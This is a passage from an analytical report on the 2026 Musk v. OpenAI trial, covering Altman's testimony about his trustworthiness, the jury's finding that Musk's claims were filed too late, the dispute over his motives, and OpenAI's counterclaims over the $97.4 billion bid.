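Molo's first question was "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Molo asked whether he didn't know, and Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," according to Futurism. He conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth, but denied lying to advance his business interests. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026), Molo told him that was not the question, and Altman then said, "I do not think so."

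Molo had more to work with than Altman's manner. Four people who had worked closely with him had already testified against him:

- Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.
- Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.
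- Helen Toner, a former director, said the board had acted on a pattern of behavior involving "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight.
- Tasha McCauley, another former director, described "a toxic culture of lying".

Altman said he did not know what they had said but disagreed with it. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." When Molo reminded him that the board had accused him of not being candid, he answered that it had asked him to come back the next morning.

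That reply does not clear Altman. Taylor said the board took him back to save the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever gave the same reason for changing sides, saying he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Sutskever regretted his part in the firing but did not say that his memo had been wrong.

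Taylor is the strongest witness on the other side. He testified that he had found nothing to justify the firing and that Altman had been "forthright with me". However, he joined the board after the events in question and owed his seat to the settlement that brought Altman back.

Molo also used a statement Altman had made to the Senate in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". He did have an indirect interest, through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. On the stand he admitted that he had not mentioned it, and said that people understood what it meant to be a passive investor in venture funds. Molo asked whether Altman had taken Kennedy for a very sophisticated investor. Reports of the exchange did not give the size of the fund interest. Altman's statement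 was true of direct ownership, but Kennedy had asked about money, so the answer was incomplete.

### What rested on Altman's word

Molo said in his closing argument that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win otherwise. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that all the documents and every other important witness corroborated him.

Molo went too far, because the jury did not need to trust Altman to accept that Microsoft had invested $13 billion, that the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, or that the nonprofit had the power to appoint its directors. Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, also supported Altman on Musk's gifts, testifying that he did not recall Musk attaching any special conditions to them.

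But Eddy's claim was no better, given what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had said under oath. Altman's explanations of why the caps had to be removed, how far he stayed out of deals with his own companies, and why the board fired him all depended heavily on his own testimony. The first two were relevant to whether he had run OpenAI for the charity's benefit. The firing was less relevant to the claims that remained after Musk dropped his fraud claims.

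## Why Musk sued when he did: the time limit, the charge of harassment and the counterclaims

Altman and OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. They also argued that he sued to slow OpenAI down after founding a competing company, xAI, in 2023. The jury didn't have to consider that argument, and OpenAI's own claims against Musk were not part of the trial.

### The deadlines

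A statute of limitations is the legal deadline for bringing a claim. According to Local News Matters, Gonzalez Rogers told the jury to apply a limit of three years to the charitable trust claim and two years to unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, so his charitable trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 5, 2021, that he had it. For unjust enrichment, the cutoff was August 5, 2022. He did not sue Microsoft until November 14, 2024, and that claim also had a three-year limit, so its cutoff was November 14, 2021.

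MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gave August 2021 as the cutoff for both claims against Altman. The discrepancy matters little because most of the disputed events happened before August 2021 or after August 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk complains on Twitter about Microsoft's influence and stops paying OpenAI's rent |
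| March 2021 | Microsoft adds $2 billion |
| August 5, 2021 | Cutoff for the charitable trust claim |
| August 5, 2022 | Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim |
| Late 2022 | Musk, by his account, realizes that OpenAI has betrayed the charity |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI |

### What Musk knew before the cutoff

Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary before the public did. Altman sent him a draft of the announcement, and Musk asked him to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, added that Altman had kept him informed about fundraising through 2018, and that Musk had turned down equity in the subsidiary and raised no objection to it.

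The time limit was a serious problem for Musk because his case relied on what happened in 2019. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), he claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its mission by moving its employees and intellectual property to a for-profit. OpenAI made that move in 2019, when it set up the subsidiary. Musk may not have known then how much OpenAI had moved, but he knew enough to ask, and the deadline ran from when he should have known.

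His complaint in September 2020 was probably worse for him. After Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's language model, Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, brought up the tweet repeatedly at trial. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay open source, but he had publicly complained almost a year before the cutoff that it had not.

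Shivon Zilis was another possible source of information for Musk. She had carried messages between him and his co-founders in 2017, and she later joined OpenAI's board. Altman was still using her as a go-between in February 2023, when he asked her whether he should praise Musk publicly. Her seat on the board does not show what she told Musk, but OpenAI did not need that evidence, given what Altman had sent him directly.

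In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI had argued that the time limit began to run even earlier, because Musk's own suspicions in 2017 should have led him to investigate. It made this argument against the fraud claims and a version of the unjust enrichment claim that rested on fraud, but not against the trust claim. For the trust claim, 2017 would have been too early anyway, because OpenAI had not yet moved its work out of the nonprofit.

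OpenAI's argument against the rest of the unjust enrichment claim was simpler. It said the two-year limit ran from Musk's last payment at the latest. He stopped paying the rent in September 2020, so by that count he missed the deadline by almost two years. The jury instructions, as Local News Matters described them, used a test more favorable to him, based on what he knew or should have known.

The defense was slightly awkward to argue, since Altman's lawyers had to say both that Musk had known about his claims for years and that those claims had never been valid. The two positions are compatible because a person can know all the facts behind a claim that has no merit.

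### Musk's explanation for the delay

Musk testified that he had not seen the earlier events as a reason to sue. According to Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, he said investors' returns in 2019 were capped, which he considered compatible with a nonprofit. When OpenAI's lawyers asked why he had not sued over the 2020 license, he said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

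Musk said he changed his mind because he heard in late 2022 that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. He reasoned that Microsoft would not invest so much without expecting a large financial return. Molo told the jury that this deal was a "horse of a different color" from the first two. If the jury had accepted that Musk could not have known earlier, both claims would have been in time.

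The size of the 2023 deal was certainly new, but its caps do not clearly distinguish it from the earlier ones. Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its 2019 investment and six times its 2023 investment. Musk's lawyers had a better point about the 2023 cap's 20 percent annual increase, which more than doubles the cap in four years and eventually makes it hardly a limit at all.

Musk's account of Altman's reassurance is harder to accept. Musk had complained in 2020 about openness and Microsoft's influence, and a promise to remain a nonprofit would not have addressed either complaint. Nadella also testified that Musk never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. Musk's claim that he saw nothing wrong before late 2022 is consistent with his silence until then, but it does not explain why he said nothing to Nadella afterward.

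### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported that they had to answer only two of the eight questions on the form. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, saying that the evidence for it was why she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the trust claim.

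The jurors therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman had breached it, or whether he had unjustly enriched himself. They also skipped two other defenses that Chakraborty found on the form, laches and unclean hands. Laches applies when a plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. Unclean hands bars claims closely related to the plaintiff's own misconduct, and OpenAI based that defense on Musk's efforts to hire its employees for a rival AI business.

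To find the trust claim late, the jurors needed to decide only that Musk should have known by August 2021 that he had a claim. They also did not have to say which event started the time limit. Some of them may even have thought that Altman broke the trust in 2019 and that Musk should have sued then. Finet wrote that the jurors concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, which goes beyond the verdict.

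After the verdict, Musk said, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" as if the jury had found that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury made no finding on whether they had.

### Whether Musk sued to harm a competitor

Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On a page titled *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, OpenAI attributed Musk's conduct to "jealousy", regret at having left, and "a desire to derail a competing AI company". It also accused him of years of harassment through "baseless lawsuits and public attacks".

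There is good evidence that Musk was competing with OpenAI while he criticized it. He incorporated xAI in March 2023 without announcing it. Days later he backed a six-month pause on developing AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A few weeks after that, his lawyer demanded internal OpenAI documents, citing Musk's past role as a donor and director. OpenAI says that the lawyer did not mention xAI, and that when OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer warned that it would "regret this conversation." Musk announced xAI in July and first sued in February 2024.

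OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had sued only after founding xAI. That is true, but it does little to show whether Musk was angry about the charity or wanted to damage a rival. The $10 billion Microsoft deal and xAI both date from early 2023, so either motive would have led him to sue after both. The demand for documents is also consistent with either motive, since a donor who had just become suspicious would want to see the records too.

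The 2020 tweet was the best evidence that Musk was sincere. He was complaining about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI two and a half years before he incorporated xAI, so at least some of his objection predated the rivalry. But the tweet was also some of the best evidence that he sued too late.

Musk said he was protecting charities. He wrote on X that he would appeal because "creating a precedent to loot charities" would damage charitable giving in America. He also asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit, so he was not suing for the money. But he made that request only in April 2026, about 20 months after filing the federal suit, and xAI would still have benefited from his other demands. Removing Altman and Brockman and undoing OpenAI's for-profit structure would have crippled xAI's main competitor. Outside the jury's hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because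 Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space".

Musk probably had both motives. But for the claims he took to trial, his motive mattered less than Altman's side implied. If OpenAI misused charitable property, it did so whether or not Musk owned a rival. A late claim isn't necessarily malicious, since people miss deadlines for many reasons.

OpenAI's argument that courts have recognized Musk's lawsuits as "baseless" is also weaker than it sounds. In this case, Gonzalez Rogers had found enough evidence to justify a trial, and the jury rejected the claims only because Musk had filed them too late. OpenAI's second example is stronger. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's separate trade-secret suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal its secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses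 Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI left out a third case, in which X Corp. and xAI accuse it and Apple of conspiring to suppress competition. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss that suit in November 2025. He gave no reasons, so the ruling gives little indication of whether Musk's companies are right.

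### The $97.4 billion bid and the counterclaims

On February 10, 2025, six days after the hearing on Musk's request for an injunction, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The buyers were xAI and a group of investors, many of whom had put money into Musk's other companies. Altman replied on X with "no thank you" and an offer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later.

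That April, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI, calling the bid a sham. The plaintiffs were the nonprofit and two of its for-profit companies, not Altman himself. They had two legal theories:

- Unfair competition. California law prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, and OpenAI said Musk had pretended to want its assets in order to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring.
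- Tortious interference. OpenAI said Musk had knowingly disrupted its relationships with investors, employees and customers, which were likely to bring it future business.

OpenAI asked for damages, including punitive damages, and an order barring Musk from doing anything similar. It also described a long campaign of hostile posts, lawsuits and letters to regulators, but both claims centered on the bid.

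Some of OpenAI's evidence was strong. The offer came with no proof of financing, and none of the investors had examined OpenAI's business. Musk's lawyer gave the letter to *The Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. Ron Baron, one of the investors, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the purpose was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI even argued that the price was a joke, a reference to the character 974 Praf in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

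In a footnote, OpenAI cited an Axios headline reporting that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. This suggests he cared more about stopping the restructuring than about the purchase, but it does not show whether he wanted to stop it for the charity's sake or for xAI's.

OpenAI complained that Musk's bid was an attempt to artificially raise the minimum value of the nonprofit's assets. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of Altman's defense, because he later testified that he had tried to maximize the nonprofit's value, and a high public offer should have helped him do that. The price was not absurd either. When the restructuring closed eight months later, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered, although his bid was for all of the nonprofit's assets and the later figure covered only its shares.

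The harm may also be difficult to prove. OpenAI had to pay advisers and use employees' time to evaluate the offer, but it was more tentative about the effect on investors, saying the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital. About a year later it raised $122 billion.

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they targeted protected speech and petitioning (Mealey's, 2025). She refused on August 12, 2025. California's litigation privilege protects statements made as part of a lawsuit, but she found that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from his advocacy in court to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). In the same order, she dismissed Musk's racketeering claims for good.

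When the judge refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims, she assumed that the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and decided only whether they would amount to a legal claim. BNN Bloomberg's headline, *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025), was accurate, but headlines about the ruling could give the impression that she had found harassment.

### After the verdict

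Musk's lawyer summed up his response to the verdict in one word, "appeal", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and accused Gonzalez Rogers of using the jury as "a fig leaf". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she had suggested an appeal would be difficult. When someone should have known about a claim is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

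The advisory jury makes the appeal less predictable. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would have to challenge the judge's own decision, and the nine jurors' agreement with her would count for less than an ordinary jury's verdict. Musk's "fig leaf" remark is unfair, however, because the judge let the jurors deliberate first and they reached their answer without her.

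News reports from May describe Musk's promise to appeal, but it is unclear whether he has done so. The appeal that xAI filed with the Ninth Circuit in July 2026 concerns the trade-secret case. OpenAI's *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI* says the court "has affirmed" the verdict, which most likely means that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, not that an appeals court upheld it. She said on May 18 that she would issue a short written ruling, but it is also unclear what that ruling contained.

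OpenAI's counterclaims remained after Musk's claims ended. On the day of the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer said the company would go ahead with them. Their status as of December 2026 is uncertain, and no court is known to have decided whether the bid was a sham.
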